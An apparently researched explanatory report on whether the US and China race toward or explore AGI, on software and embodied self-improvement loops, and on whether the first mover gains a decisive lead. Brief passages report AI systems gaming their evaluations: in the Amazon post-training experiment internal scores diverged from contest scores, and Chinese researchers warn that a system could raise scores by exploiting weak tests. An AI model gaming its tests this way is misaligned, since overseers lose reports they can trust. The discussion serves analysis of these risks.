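# Racing toward AGI or exploring it: how national goals shape the path a government takes

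## What racing and exploring mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is hypothetical AI that could do most or all of the cognitive work people do. The United States and China, whose companies build the strongest AI systems, both have to decide what place it should have in national policy. A government is racing if it treats AGI as something it must reach before a rival does. Exploring means treating AGI as an open research question and supporting several approaches to it, while using existing AI for nearer aims such as economic growth. Much of the debate in Washington assumes a race, whereas China's 15th Five-Year Plan, the economic programme of March 2026, uses the verb "explore" for AGI.

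### Basic terms, and who does what

Definitions of AGI differ, which matters to anyone who wants to reach it first. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) defines it as a system that matches the most competent humans in every cognitive capacity and every field, and pursues complex goals on its own over long periods. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) requires only that the system do *most* cognitive tasks as well as the most competent people. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* uses a still looser standard, human-level performance on most cognitive tasks. A laboratory could meet the loosest of these definitions well before the strictest. Rendall and colleagues note that a few researchers think AGI already exists, while the 2,778 experts in a 2023 survey put even odds on AI outperforming people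 at nearly all tasks by 2047. That gap reflects disagreement about both the facts and the meaning of AGI.

Superintelligence lies further on. Rendall and colleagues suggest that it might stand as far above people as people stand above frogs or fieldmice.

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Compute means the chips and computing time used to train and run AI. American firms control roughly 70 percent of the world's AI compute and Chinese firms around 10 percent, according to an article in Foreign Affairs.

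In both the United States and China, companies build the models, and governments fund, restrict and direct their work. Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent roughly $80 billion on AI in 2025 alone, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. Washington controls exports of advanced chips but has also lifted restrictions at home. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) notes that Donald Trump began his second term by rescinding an order that had required AI companies to report basic safety information. Beijing actively supports its AI industry, steers it toward factories and robots, and limits imports of American chips to protect its own chipmakers, according to the Brookings commentary on China's multiple races.

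Outsiders often misjudge how far the Chinese state commands its companies. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, the technology executive Alvin Graylin describes laboratories that compete for customers far more than they coordinate. He adds that the state can still direct them when it sees a critical national interest, and that it has recently pushed some of them to tune their models for Chinese chips. The claim that "China is racing" may therefore be true of a company but false of the government, or the other way round.

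### The contrast between the two words

In *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, a spring 2026 essay for the newsletter ChinaTalk, Zilan Qian looks ahead to the time "when Beijing decides to 'race' towards AGI rather than 'explore' it". She describes Beijing as currently "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled". "AGI-pilled" is slang for fully convinced of AGI's importance.

Qian does not define "racing" or "exploring." She expects that even if Beijing decided to race, it would not rush to build the self-improving software that American laboratories have in mind, because many Chinese researchers pursue AGI through machines that learn by acting in the physical world. In her view, the decision to race would add urgency but leave the technical approach much the same, and any workable definitions of the two terms have to allow for that.

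### Racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give the most precise definition. An actor races to AGI if its actions on frontier AI are "primarily driven by the goal to speed up one's AI development" and so to reach AGI before others. Under this definition, motive determines whether an actor is racing. A racer usually has two priorities, avoiding rules that would slow its own developers and slowing its competitors. Neither priority alone proves that a government is racing, since it may avoid regulation for reasons unrelated to AGI.

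They also require a defined goal state, a point at which the contest is over. Countries compete over national income, but there is no "GDP race", because no level of income ends the competition. For AGI the goal state is a decisive strategic advantage, a term that the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses for a lead big enough to permit complete world domination. Strictly, then, AGI only stands in for whatever level of AI would confer such a lead. Four beliefs make racing toward it look sensible:

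- AGI is feasible soon.
- Sole control of AGI would bring a decisive strategic advantage.
- A nation's security and prosperity depend on who holds that advantage.
- Some other actor is racing already, or probably will.

A state that acts on these beliefs is racing even if they are false. Graylin objects that AI has no finish line, because development is continuous and rivals copy what works. Even America's nuclear monopoly, he notes, lasted only four years. If he is right, racing is a mistake, but governments can still keep doing it for a long time.

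*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a race as needing at least two competitors trying to win. A country can still be racing on its own if it believes it has a rival. The United States built the atomic bomb largely because it believed it had to beat Hitler to it. *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010), the US Department of Energy's history of the programme, records that President Roosevelt approved uranium research in October 1939 because he could not risk Germany alone possessing such a weapon. German scientists did work on fission, but they were little nearer to a bomb at the end of the war than at its start.

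### Exploring

A state is exploring when it supports work toward AGI without committing to one technical route, setting a deadline, or needing to be first.

The definition of exploring includes a clause about support because it would otherwise cover every government that has never considered AGI. An exploring state funds research, or at least protects it, and would welcome a result. Even a rich country that put enormous sums into several lines of research could be exploring, if it were content for the result to come in 2035 or 2050, from its own laboratories or someone else's.

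Outsiders can check some of the three absences much more confidently than others. Budgets and research programmes show roughly how many routes a state supports. A deadline usually appears in a plan or a speech, because its purpose is to make people hurry. Sam Altman of OpenAI, for example, has publicly given 2028 as the target for AI that builds its own successor. It is much harder to know whether a government would accept second place, and officials may not know themselves until a rival announces something alarming.

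### Arms races, deployment and pacing

Racing to AGI is different from an arms race, though writers often treat them as the same. In an arms race, each side builds up its forces because the other does, and this can continue for decades with no winner. Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* describes Washington as seeing "a single finish line and a single victor", and compares this with both the space race and the Cold War nuclear buildup. Only the space race had anything like a finish line, the Moon landing. Graylin distinguishes a simple race, which has a clear finish line and one winner, from an arms race, which is dominated by secrecy and denial. He adds the innovation race, which has many rounds and many winners, and the platform race, which depends on whose technology everyone else builds on.

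An AGI race could turn into an arms race, and a racer's attempts to hold back its competitor are already a kind of denial. Yet as of October 2026, Rendall and colleagues did not see the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) examines the "arms race frame", which presents AI as a contest for supremacy and protection against foreign threats, and argues that policymakers and industry leaders use it to resist regulation. They can use this rhetoric whether or not AGI is the main aim of their government's actions on frontier AI.

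Competition in deployment, the spread of existing AI through the economy and the state, causes more confusion still, because people call that a race too. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, and Jim Mitre of the research organisation RAND count at least five races between the United States and China. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, list them as follows:

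| Race | What the contest is about | Does it have a finish line? |
|---|---|---|
| To innovate | Reaching AGI first | Yes, if AGI brings a decisive advantage |
| To integrate AI into national security | Turning new models into military and intelligence strength | No |
| To integrate AI into the economy | Productivity, with the disruption kept in hand | No |
| To shape the global AI ecosystem | Whose chips, data centres and standards other countries use | No, though officials may set a target share |
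| To the bottom | Cutting corners on safety under pressure | None that anyone wants to reach |

The races and their subjects come from Kahl and Mitre, and the last column applies Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's test. Only the race to innovate is racing in the sense defined above. The race to the bottom is hardly a contest, since no government tries to win it, and Kahl and Mitre include it as the one to avoid. They think the United States narrowly leads the sprint for AGI but is in a far more precarious position elsewhere. China, for instance, leads the world in installing industrial robots. They also think being first may matter less as frontier models become easier to obtain, in which case the advantage would go to whoever uses them best.

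Pacing means deliberately limiting the speed of frontier AI development. An exploring state has no deadline, but it can still let its laboratories go as fast as their chips allow. The two are easy to confuse because both look slow compared with racing. Pacing also depends on motive. Graylin points out that Beijing slows its own laboratories by making them seek approval to buy American chips, but its purpose, according to the Brookings account, is to favour Chinese chipmakers. That makes the approval requirement industrial policy rather than pacing, though it also fits poorly with racing.

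Mutual deterrence is harder to classify. The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors have proposed an arrangement in which each power threatens to sabotage any rival project that comes close to superintelligence. Although racers also slow their competitors, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not count this as racing, because each side's threat slows the other and neither speeds up.

### Three hard cases

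Suppose a government fears that a rival will reach AGI first but hasn't settled on how to get there itself, so it funds five routes at full speed. Judged by motive, it is racing, regardless of how many routes it funds.

The bomb programme came very close to this case. In early 1942 American officials could see two kinds of weapon. One used uranium-235, which they hoped to separate from ordinary uranium by gaseous diffusion, centrifuge or electromagnetic means. The other used plutonium, which would have to be made in a uranium pile, an early nuclear reactor. Vannevar Bush, who ran wartime research, wanted recommendations on every approach "regardless of cost", according to the Nuclear Museum. Reviewers in May 1942 found no method clearly ahead and, according to the Department of Energy's *Difficult Choices*, recommended pushing all four as fast as possible to full production planning. So many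 routes were kept open partly because officials were in a hurry, and betting on the wrong one could have delayed them by years.

When a government has no AGI goal but its companies are racing to build AGI, the country hosts a race in which the state is not taking part. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* includes the claim that the existing AGI race is mainly between American companies. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) distinguishes the contest among a handful of companies from the one between two superpowers.

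Companies can race toward AGI without any push from a government. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, the economists Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that choose between speed and safety. Firms expect to gain from achieving AGI when the market is below a critical size, but above that size they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. This result does not depend on national ambition. The model cannot show what drives any actual laboratory, but it does show that a race among companies is weak evidence of what their government wants. Governments may not even know that companies are racing. According to Graylin, neither Washington nor Beijing had any significant idea of what the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek had achieved before its models became famous in January 2025.

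A government is racing once it starts protecting or speeding up its companies' push toward AGI *in order to* get there first. Other countries may struggle to tell when this happens, because a government that leaves its companies alone out of indifference looks much like one that leaves them alone so that they will win.

The remaining case is a state that wants only to lead in deployment. It may compete fiercely, setting deadlines and quotas and tracking its rival's robot numbers every quarter. It is still not racing to AGI, because the competition has no defined endpoint, so a country that leads in factory automation this year can fall behind the next.

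American officials have used the word "race" for this kind of contest. Kahl and Mitre quote David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, describing winning as having 80 percent of the world use American technology. *The Real AI Race*, published in Foreign Affairs, reports that he also cited the need to win the AI race as a reason for selling advanced chips to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Exporting chips makes good sense if the goal is market share, but it is more doubtful if the goal is to reach AGI first, since every chip sold abroad is one that an American laboratory cannot use. What "race" means in an official speech therefore depends on what the speaker wants to win.

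### Two separate questions

The hard cases become clear only when one asks why and how fast a state is moving toward AGI, and also how many technical routes it is keeping open. "Race" describes motive and speed. "Explore", as people ordinarily use it, also describes the number of routes, which is why the two words look like opposites.

Exploring in the full sense, with all three absences, excludes racing, because a state cannot both need to be first and not need to be. But the absence of a single route is independent of the other two. If a state is desperate to win but unsure how, it races and explores at once, as the United States did in May 1942. A state convinced that it knows the way might race down only one route. A state might also back a single approach patiently for decades with no rival in mind, which is neither racing nor exploring.

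The answers can also change separately. When Brigadier General Leslie Groves took over the bomb programme in September 1942, he moved quickly to reduce the number of methods being pursued and dropped the centrifuge, while the fear of a German bomb persisted. An Allied intelligence mission called Alsos dispelled that fear in 1944. The Americans still finished the bomb, although the original reason for the race had gone.

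## Two accounts of how AI could improve itself

Two of the most discussed routes to AGI depend on recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI does the research to build better AI, which then does that research better. In the software loop, AI systems automate coding and AI research and need little from the physical world. In the embodied loop, AI learns by acting in the physical world, mostly through robots, and the results go back into training. The leading American laboratories talk mainly about software, and many prominent Chinese researchers talk mainly about robots, but each country is working on both loops.

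### What makes improvement recursive

The British mathematician I. J. Good proposed in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) quotes his conclusion that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make". Later writers made the idea more exact. According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), Eliezer Yudkowsky defined recursive self-improvement (RSI) as self-improvement that expands a system's capacity to improve, not only its performance at tasks. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a mathematical design, could rewrite any part of its own code once it had proved the change would help.

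*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that recursive self-improvement (RSI) can happen across a whole research operation of people, AI agents, automated tests and computers, as long as each cycle's gains add to the capacity for the next. It doesn't require a single program that rewrites itself.

An AI system can also get better without getting any better at improving. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Improves the Robot?*, separate the two formally. They write one round of improvement as

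(Θₖ₊₁, Hₖ₊₁, Φₖ₊₁) = Φₖ(Θₖ, Hₖ, Φₖ; Dₖ₊₁)

where k counts the rounds. Θ stands for the trained models, and H for the software around them, such as prompts, memory and tools. D is the stored record of what happened when the system acted. Φ is the improvement procedure, which proposes changes and decides which to keep. Because Φ is also one of the things that Φ acts on, the procedure can revise itself.

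The improvement counts as recursive only if each revised procedure produces a system that scores higher across several tasks than the one the previous procedure produces from the same starting system, experience and budget. The procedure must not be able to read or change the tests, since otherwise it might learn to satisfy its own standard without producing anything better. Zhou and colleagues wrote this definition for robots, but it would also work for software.

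### The software loop

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes AI research as a series of steps in which a failure at any point can hold up the rest. If AI takes over enough of the steps, the series becomes a loop:

1. Models write the code for training, preparing data and testing.
2. They run experiments, watch for crashes and fix what breaks.
3. They compare the results and choose training methods, such as a different mix of data.
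4. The best methods go into training a successor, which takes over the work and begins again at the first step.

At present people direct this work and decide what is worth trying. In a fully closed loop, AI would make those decisions too.

An experiment at Amazon automated much of the third step. In *A-Evolve-Training*, Shi, He and colleagues (2026) had AI agents work on post-training, the stage in which developers refine a model that has already had its basic training. The model had 30 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. The aim was to do well in a public contest of logic puzzles set by the chipmaker Nvidia. In each of four rounds, eight agents started from the same human-built training software. One kept the standard method, to show how much scores varied by chance, and the other seven tried different changes. Another agent collected the results, and another rewrote the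 search plan for the next round, under rules it couldn't edit. The final model scored 0.86, against 0.87 for the best human entry, and ranked eighth among roughly 4,000.

In the later rounds, the agents found changes that raised their internal test score as high as 0.94, while the contest score stayed at 0.84 or 0.85. The system responded by looking for changes that might lower the internal score and raise the contest score. Shi and colleagues call this discovery rather than mere optimisation. This reading is generous because the fixed rules already required the planning agent to trust the contest leaderboard over the internal test. Because the leaderboard also guided the search, the final score is a weaker check than a test kept back until the end would have been.

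The experiment was fairly close to recursive, since the search plan changed between rounds and the contest scores rose. But each new plan could draw on the results of earlier rounds, so the gains may have come from more information rather than a better way of searching. The experiment also did not use the newly trained model to work on the next round.

Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, doubts that experiments like this lead to RSI. In Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*, he calls AI producing better and better AI by itself "nonsense", and notes that programs have refined themselves through feedback for decades. He argues that a system would also have to enhance its own hardware and test itself exhaustively in the real world. These requirements seem more likely to limit a software loop than to prevent one, because better training methods can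 get more out of the same chips. His point about testing is harder to answer. In the Amazon experiment, for example, the internal score was misleading.

### What the laboratories report about themselves

Most of the evidence on how far the software loop has closed comes from the companies trying to close it, and code is the easiest thing for them to count. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Claude models wrote more than 80 percent of the lines of code that the company merged to production in May, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90 percent or more when they include scripts and experimental code.

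The share of code written by AI is a poor measure of productivity, and it doesn't show who decided what the code should do. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the real gain. When it polled 130 research staff in March, the median respondent estimated that AI let them produce about four times as much. Anthropic thinks this estimate was also somewhat high.

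Anthropic tests how well each model it releases can run experiments. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and must make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The speed-up depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code was, so Anthropic is not training its real models 52 times faster. The two models' results can still be usefully compared because both had the same task.

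People keep their largest advantage in choosing what to investigate. Anthropic examined 129 moments at which its researchers had taken a wrong turn, and had its models suggest a next step. A separate Claude model, which could see how each session had ended, judged the suggestions. The best model's suggestion beat the human choice 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. This sample favoured the models because Anthropic had picked moments where the human had chosen badly. At 127 other moments, where the human had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20 percent of the time.

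However, AI agents can already do a good deal of research alone when given a problem and a way to score answers. In April 2026 Anthropic asked a group of agents whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In a combined 800 hours of work, the agents closed 97 percent of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the best result the strong model could reach with correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent in a week. The agents' result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

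In September 2026 Anthropic published the R&D Automation Index, a prototype measure of all its AI research and development. The index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude had reached AL4 for 26 percent of the work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. At AL4 the AI "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. More than 90 percent of the work was at or above AL3, the level at which AI collaborates under close human direction. None of the measured work had reached AL5. Anthropic based the index on Slack messages and other internal records, so the percentages probably depend partly on how staff write about their work.

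OpenAI uses a job title as its measure. On 6 September 2026 it announced that it had achieved its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent running time for every human workday. Running time doesn't measure output, though, because an agent can run for eight hours without making progress. In the previous six months, more than half of the agents' successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed at least one human intervention. Very little of what the agents produced was high-level planning. OpenAI describes its measurements as preliminary.

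These figures show AI doing much more of the work than it did a year earlier. None of them measures whether one round of AI-assisted research makes the next round more productive, as RSI requires. Even when AI speeds up some steps, slower ones can limit the overall pace. Anthropic found that human code review became a bottleneck once Claude was writing so much code. A sceptic quoted in Der Spiegel (2026) similarly argues that developers still have to check AI-written code line by line, and that people still decide which part of the code the AI should improve.

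### The embodied loop

Many Chinese researchers doubt that text and software are enough for human-level intelligence. Qian uses a description from Zhang Peng, chief executive of the Chinese AI company Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), to explain their alternative.

Suppose a robot has to lift a full cup of tea. It first needs to perceive the scene through several media, which researchers call multimodality. Language alone would give it the instruction but not the position of the cup. Next, it uses a world model to predict how the cup and the tea will respond to a particular movement. Unlike a language model, which predicts the next word, a world model predicts the next state of the surroundings, so the robot can test a movement in simulation before making it. The robot then lifts the cup, and the result, spilled or not, goes back into training as a reinforcement signal that makes successful behaviour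 more likely. It then tries again with the altered model.

Advocates of this loop value the body mainly for the data it generates. A virtual world can supply plenty of synthetic data, but these advocates think the physical world is far more complex and provides training signals that simulations can hardly match.

In Zhang Peng's version, a machine learns from what it does. By Zhou and colleagues' definitions, this is self-improvement, but it is recursive only if the machine also improves the way it learns. Wu Yongming, the chief executive of Alibaba, includes that step. He argues that existing data, however vast, is limited to what people have already expressed, so AI needs to spread into the physical world and get feedback from it. With enough of that feedback, he expects AI to build its own training infrastructure, improve its data pipelines and upgrade its own architecture, and much of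 that work would happen in software.

Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University, who pioneered the study of embodied AI in China in the 1980s, has a more philosophical reason for giving AI a body. He objects to treating thinking as separable from the body and its environment, because he thinks genuine intelligence emerges only when an agent perceives the world, acts on it and learns from the result. He expects AI to pass through three stages, in which language models interact with people, then agents interact with the virtual world, and finally embodied AI interacts with the physical world.

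Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, one of the highest honours in computing, agrees that AI needs embodiment to understand the physical world. But he maintains that large models will remain the foundation for later advances, including robots.

These differences affect what a country should build first. If Yao is right, investment in robots can't replace investment in large models. Zhang Bo's stages also put language models and software agents before robots, but in his view progress in software would never be enough without a body. Wu's argument is a reason to put AI to work in as many physical settings as possible, since those settings supply the data.

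Nobody has yet built the loop that Wu describes. Companies are working on parts of it, and Alibaba and Ant Group have released models meant to serve as a robot's brain. Chinese local governments have paid for training camps where hundreds of robots practise real tasks. People operate some of these robots by remote control, so even collecting data still relies on human labour.

### Why the physical world slows the loop

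A program that fails a software test can usually start again from a saved copy, but if a robot drops a cup of tea, someone has to replace the cup before it can try again.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to several features of physical work. A robot's sensors record what happened only partially and with noise, which makes it hard to tell why an attempt failed. The same action may turn out differently next time, so every proposed improvement needs repeated trials. Resetting the scene takes work, hardware fails, and a mistake can injure someone nearby. A physics simulator avoids many of these problems, but it reproduces contact and motion only approximately.

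Software research loses some of its advantage as models grow. Shi and colleagues contrast experiments on very small models, which take minutes, with training runs on their 30-billion-parameter model, which take weeks. They estimate, for illustration rather than from measurement, that running an experiment costs about a thousand times as much at the larger scale. A laboratory can't keep retrying at that scale, although failed experiments still don't break anything.

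There is also less evidence for an embodied loop. Zhou and colleagues grade robots from L0 to L5. An L0 robot keeps no improvements it made on its own. An L1 robot gets better at a single task through a fixed procedure, and an L2 robot also improves the procedure. L3 and L4 extend those two abilities across several tasks. L5 requires independent evidence, from controlled comparisons, that each update brings a larger gain than the one before. The research that Zhou and colleagues surveyed showed much progress in self-improvement, but none of it demonstrated physical RSI.

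Qian therefore describes the Chinese loop as "far slower to close" than the American one. Anthropic suggests the software loop could come first and robotics might quickly follow. Zhang Bo would presumably reply that software without a body can't reach the necessary level of intelligence, and no experiment has yet settled that disagreement.

### Both countries pursue both loops

The divide between the two loops is only partly national. Google DeepMind and the American company World Labs are building world models. *Who Improves the Robot?* has authors at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Stanford.

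Chinese institutions were working on the software loop before they said much about RSI. In September 2025, the state-backed Shanghai Innovation Institute published research on a system that records how AI agents use tools and feeds the records directly into training. The institute says the system also discovered more than 100 new neural network architectures, or structural designs for AI models, in two days, but that number doesn't show how many were useful. A search for architectures closes a loop only if one of the designs is used in the model that runs the next search.

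MiniMax, a Chinese company that its peers regard as purely commercial, claimed in February 2026 that AI was generating 80 percent of its newly committed code, meaning changes saved to a project's record. Anthropic's similar figure is for merged code, meaning changes accepted into a shared codebase, so the two percentages may measure different things. Both figures are the companies' own counts.

In March Luo Fuli, who leads development of Xiaomi's MiMo model, predicted that "self-evolution" would be the biggest trend in AI over the next year. She was speaking to policymakers and investors at the Zhongguancun Forum, a state-backed technology event (Chow, 2026, *China races against US for AI's holy grail*).

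Qian noted in spring 2026 that neither the Shanghai institute nor MiniMax had used the term RSI to describe its work. By September some Chinese researchers were using it openly. On 10 September, 35 of them, including some from ByteDance, Tsinghua and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, posted a preprint called *The Last AI Built by Humans*. The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026) explains the preprint's five levels. At Level 1 AI carries out upgrades that people designed, and at Level 2 it diagnoses its own weaknesses and decides how to fix them. Levels 3 and 4 give it control over what it learns next and how it adapts after release. At Level 5 it can redesign the improvement process itself.

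The preprint's authors sorted 491 existing papers by level. They placed 75.4 percent at Levels 1 and 2, and 5.9 percent at Level 5. That second figure, about 29 papers, sounds more dramatic than it is. The levels record which decisions the AI controls, and sustained gains across successive generations of models remain an unsolved problem. Even at Level 5 people can set the objectives, protect the tests and veto a release. Several groups now number their scales in a similar way, but the top levels have different meanings:

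| Scale | What it grades | Condition for the top level | Work at the top level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's AL0–AL5, as Anthropic uses it | How much of the research AI does | No human takes part | None that Anthropic measured |
| *The Last AI Built by Humans*, Levels 1–5 | Which decisions about improvement AI controls | AI can redesign the improvement process | 5.9 percent of 491 papers |
| Zhou and colleagues, L0–L5 | What a robot can improve, and across how many tasks | Independent evidence that gains keep growing | None in the research surveyed |

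The preprint describes coding as the most promising route, because tests give immediate feedback on software changes, whereas feedback in robotics is slower and more expensive. At least some Chinese researchers therefore expect the software loop to advance first, much as Anthropic does. They give no timetable, according to CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve*. They acknowledge that the resources needed to build and test each new model could outweigh the benefits, and that a system might raise its scores by exploiting weak tests.

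Kayla Blomquist, an AI researcher at Oxford, told Live Science that the preprint does not provide a practical road map to RSI, although it could help people understand the technical problems and the risks. She also questioned its title, saying that because the levels describe a gradual handover, there may never be an obvious last model built by humans.

Chinese models can also power the software loop. *TrainExplorer* (2026) describes an agent that can run on Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and post-trains small models without human help. In one set of tests, its combined score was 35.66, against 31.91 for the strongest earlier agent built for the same job.

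Zhipu's leaders have drawn on both accounts. Its chief executive, Zhang Peng, has described AGI as a brain with hands and feet, while its co-founder Tang Jie has committed the company to self-training software. In an internal memo of July 2026, Tang announced a "Touch High Plan" that puts AGI ahead of short-term commercial gains. The Standard's *Zhipu AI pivots to AGI with "Touch High Plan"* lists "fully self training" among the plan's four research priorities. A Korean report on the memo, OhmyNews' *즈푸 CEO의 긴급 서한, 무슨 내용이 담겼나*, describes models that would write code, produce their own training data and train themselves. Tang also suggested that American companies are building clusters of a million or more chips for this purpose.

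In September, Zhipu said that about 60 percent of the net proceeds from a $5 billion fundraising round would go to its next GLM models and a "fully self-training system", CNA reports. That is less than $3 billion for both, and the part for self-training could be much smaller. By November, Tang was calling RSI a critical pathway to AGI and warning that it would create new risks for human oversight, according to *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* (Li, 2026).

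## Does whoever starts self-improvement first win?

If companies in both countries are trying to build AI that improves itself, one of them will probably succeed before the others, perhaps by only a few months. The case for racing depends on how much that lead would matter. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* makes the usual argument that once AI has automated the slowest steps of AI research, the best AI also improves fastest, so the leader's advantage "can only grow" until it becomes a decisive strategic advantage over everyone else.

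That answer combines five claims:

1. Automated AI research speeds itself up.
2. The resulting lead grows faster than it leaks to rivals.
3. A lead in AI capability turns into decisive power.
4. The leader keeps control of its own systems.
5. Rivals cannot stop the leader, or choose not to.

The conclusion requires all five claims to be true. If each independently had an 80 percent chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be only about one in three. But the claims are not independent, and one can make another less likely. For example, the more decisive a lead would be, the more reason a rival has to interfere.

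Even a state that can't dominate others has a first-mover advantage if having AGI first is worth more to it than having it second. That would be a reason to want the lead. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that losing is much less frightening if the winner can't dominate the other states, which may catch up in time.

### Automated research speeds itself up

The simplest argument for this claim is that AI would add many more researchers. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* forecasts that the effective workforce of each leading American laboratory will grow within a year or two from thousands to tens of thousands, and then to hundreds of thousands. Nearly all of them would be AI systems trying to make themselves smarter. If a few thousand people can produce today's rate of progress, a hundred times as many workers should produce much more.

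How much more depends on whether new ideas become harder to find as research advances. In September 2026, nine economists tried to estimate this in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). They ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating even if laboratories added no people or training chips. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration and avoid "recursive self-improvement" because writers use that term in too many ways.

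In their model, better algorithms produce a more capable AI from the same chips, and the more capable AI then finds better algorithms. The strength of each link is an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when an input rises by one percent. Acceleration sustains itself if

return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of AI capability to algorithms > 1

If the product is below one, the growth rate falls as algorithms improve, unless people or chips are added from outside. If it is exactly one, growth is exponential. If it is above one, the growth rate keeps rising.

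Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the compute needed to reach a given capability. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. In past models, multiplying training compute by about 2.7 has added roughly 6.5 points, and they assume that an equal gain in algorithmic efficiency adds the same number.

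Almost nothing is known about the remaining term, the effect of a more capable model on research, so the economists calculated how large it would have to be. Each ECI point would have to raise research productivity by 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research 15 percent more productive.

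The economists roughly estimate the actual gain at 9 percent per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. Anthropic's staff have since estimated a fourfold gain, which is probably too high. Spread over the 16 points, that gain comes to about 9 percent per point, compounded. The economists conclude that the loop has not yet been strong enough to accelerate by itself but is probably getting stronger. The effect over the last few points could also be much larger than the average.

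The gap between 9 and 15 percent is uncertain. The economists' survey of the data includes an estimate by Anson Ho of Epoch AI that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold each year. Replacing the threefold figure in their formula with this one, and changing nothing else, lowers the threshold to about 7 percent, which the loop passes. Other evidence suggests that the loop is further from the threshold. Technical workers surveyed by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times, equivalent to 2 to 4 percent per point. OpenAI has also said that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI grew 100-fold in six months. If research effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year, the return to research may be lower than 1, which would put the threshold above 15 percent.

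The main objection is that AI research needs computing power as well as researchers. According to an Epoch AI estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, only about 10 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to final training runs, and the rest went to experiments. A hundred thousand automated researchers would still have to share the available chips to test their ideas. Better algorithms may also need bigger training runs, because past improvements have helped large models more than small ones. The chips also have to be housed in data centres, and local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

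AI may also speed up only part of the work. Suppose that training a model requires two processes that each use half of the compute. Even if AI eliminated the compute needed for one of them, the total would only halve. The economists expect this kind of limit to produce growth spurts, in which progress speeds up and then stalls until AI can help with the next obstacle. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare an AI agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. They cite several researchers, including Andrej Karpathy and Terence Tao, for the view that AI has so far picked only the low-hanging fruit.

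These bottlenecks are plausible, but nobody has shown that any of them would stop the loop. In METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), two of the nine economists write that the evidence for each is not overwhelming and that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. In August 2025, METR published forecasts on the related question of whether the growth of effective compute would become three times as fast by 2029. The median expert put the chance at 20 percent and the median superforecaster at 8 percent. These forecasts predate most of the evidence from 2026.

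The race argument can also hold if self-improvement doesn't keep accelerating research. A single burst of faster research would still increase the leader's advantage if it came while the rival was working at the old speed.

### The lead grows faster than it leaks

Whether a lead widens depends partly on the same product of elasticities. If the product is above one, growth is faster at higher levels of capability, so the leader grows faster than its rival and the ratio of their capabilities rises. If it equals one, both grow at the same rate and the ratio stays constant. If it is below one, the rival has the higher growth rate and gradually closes the gap. The claim that the lead "can only grow" therefore depends on either self-sustaining acceleration or some other advantage the rival lacks.

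Money could be such an advantage. A company with a better model can earn more and buy more chips to build the next model. Cunningham and colleagues say this is already happening within individual companies. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* applies similar reasoning to countries. If economic growth keeps accelerating after AGI, a small initial lead grows until one country produces more than 99 percent of the world's output. That country could gain a decisive strategic advantage without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm.

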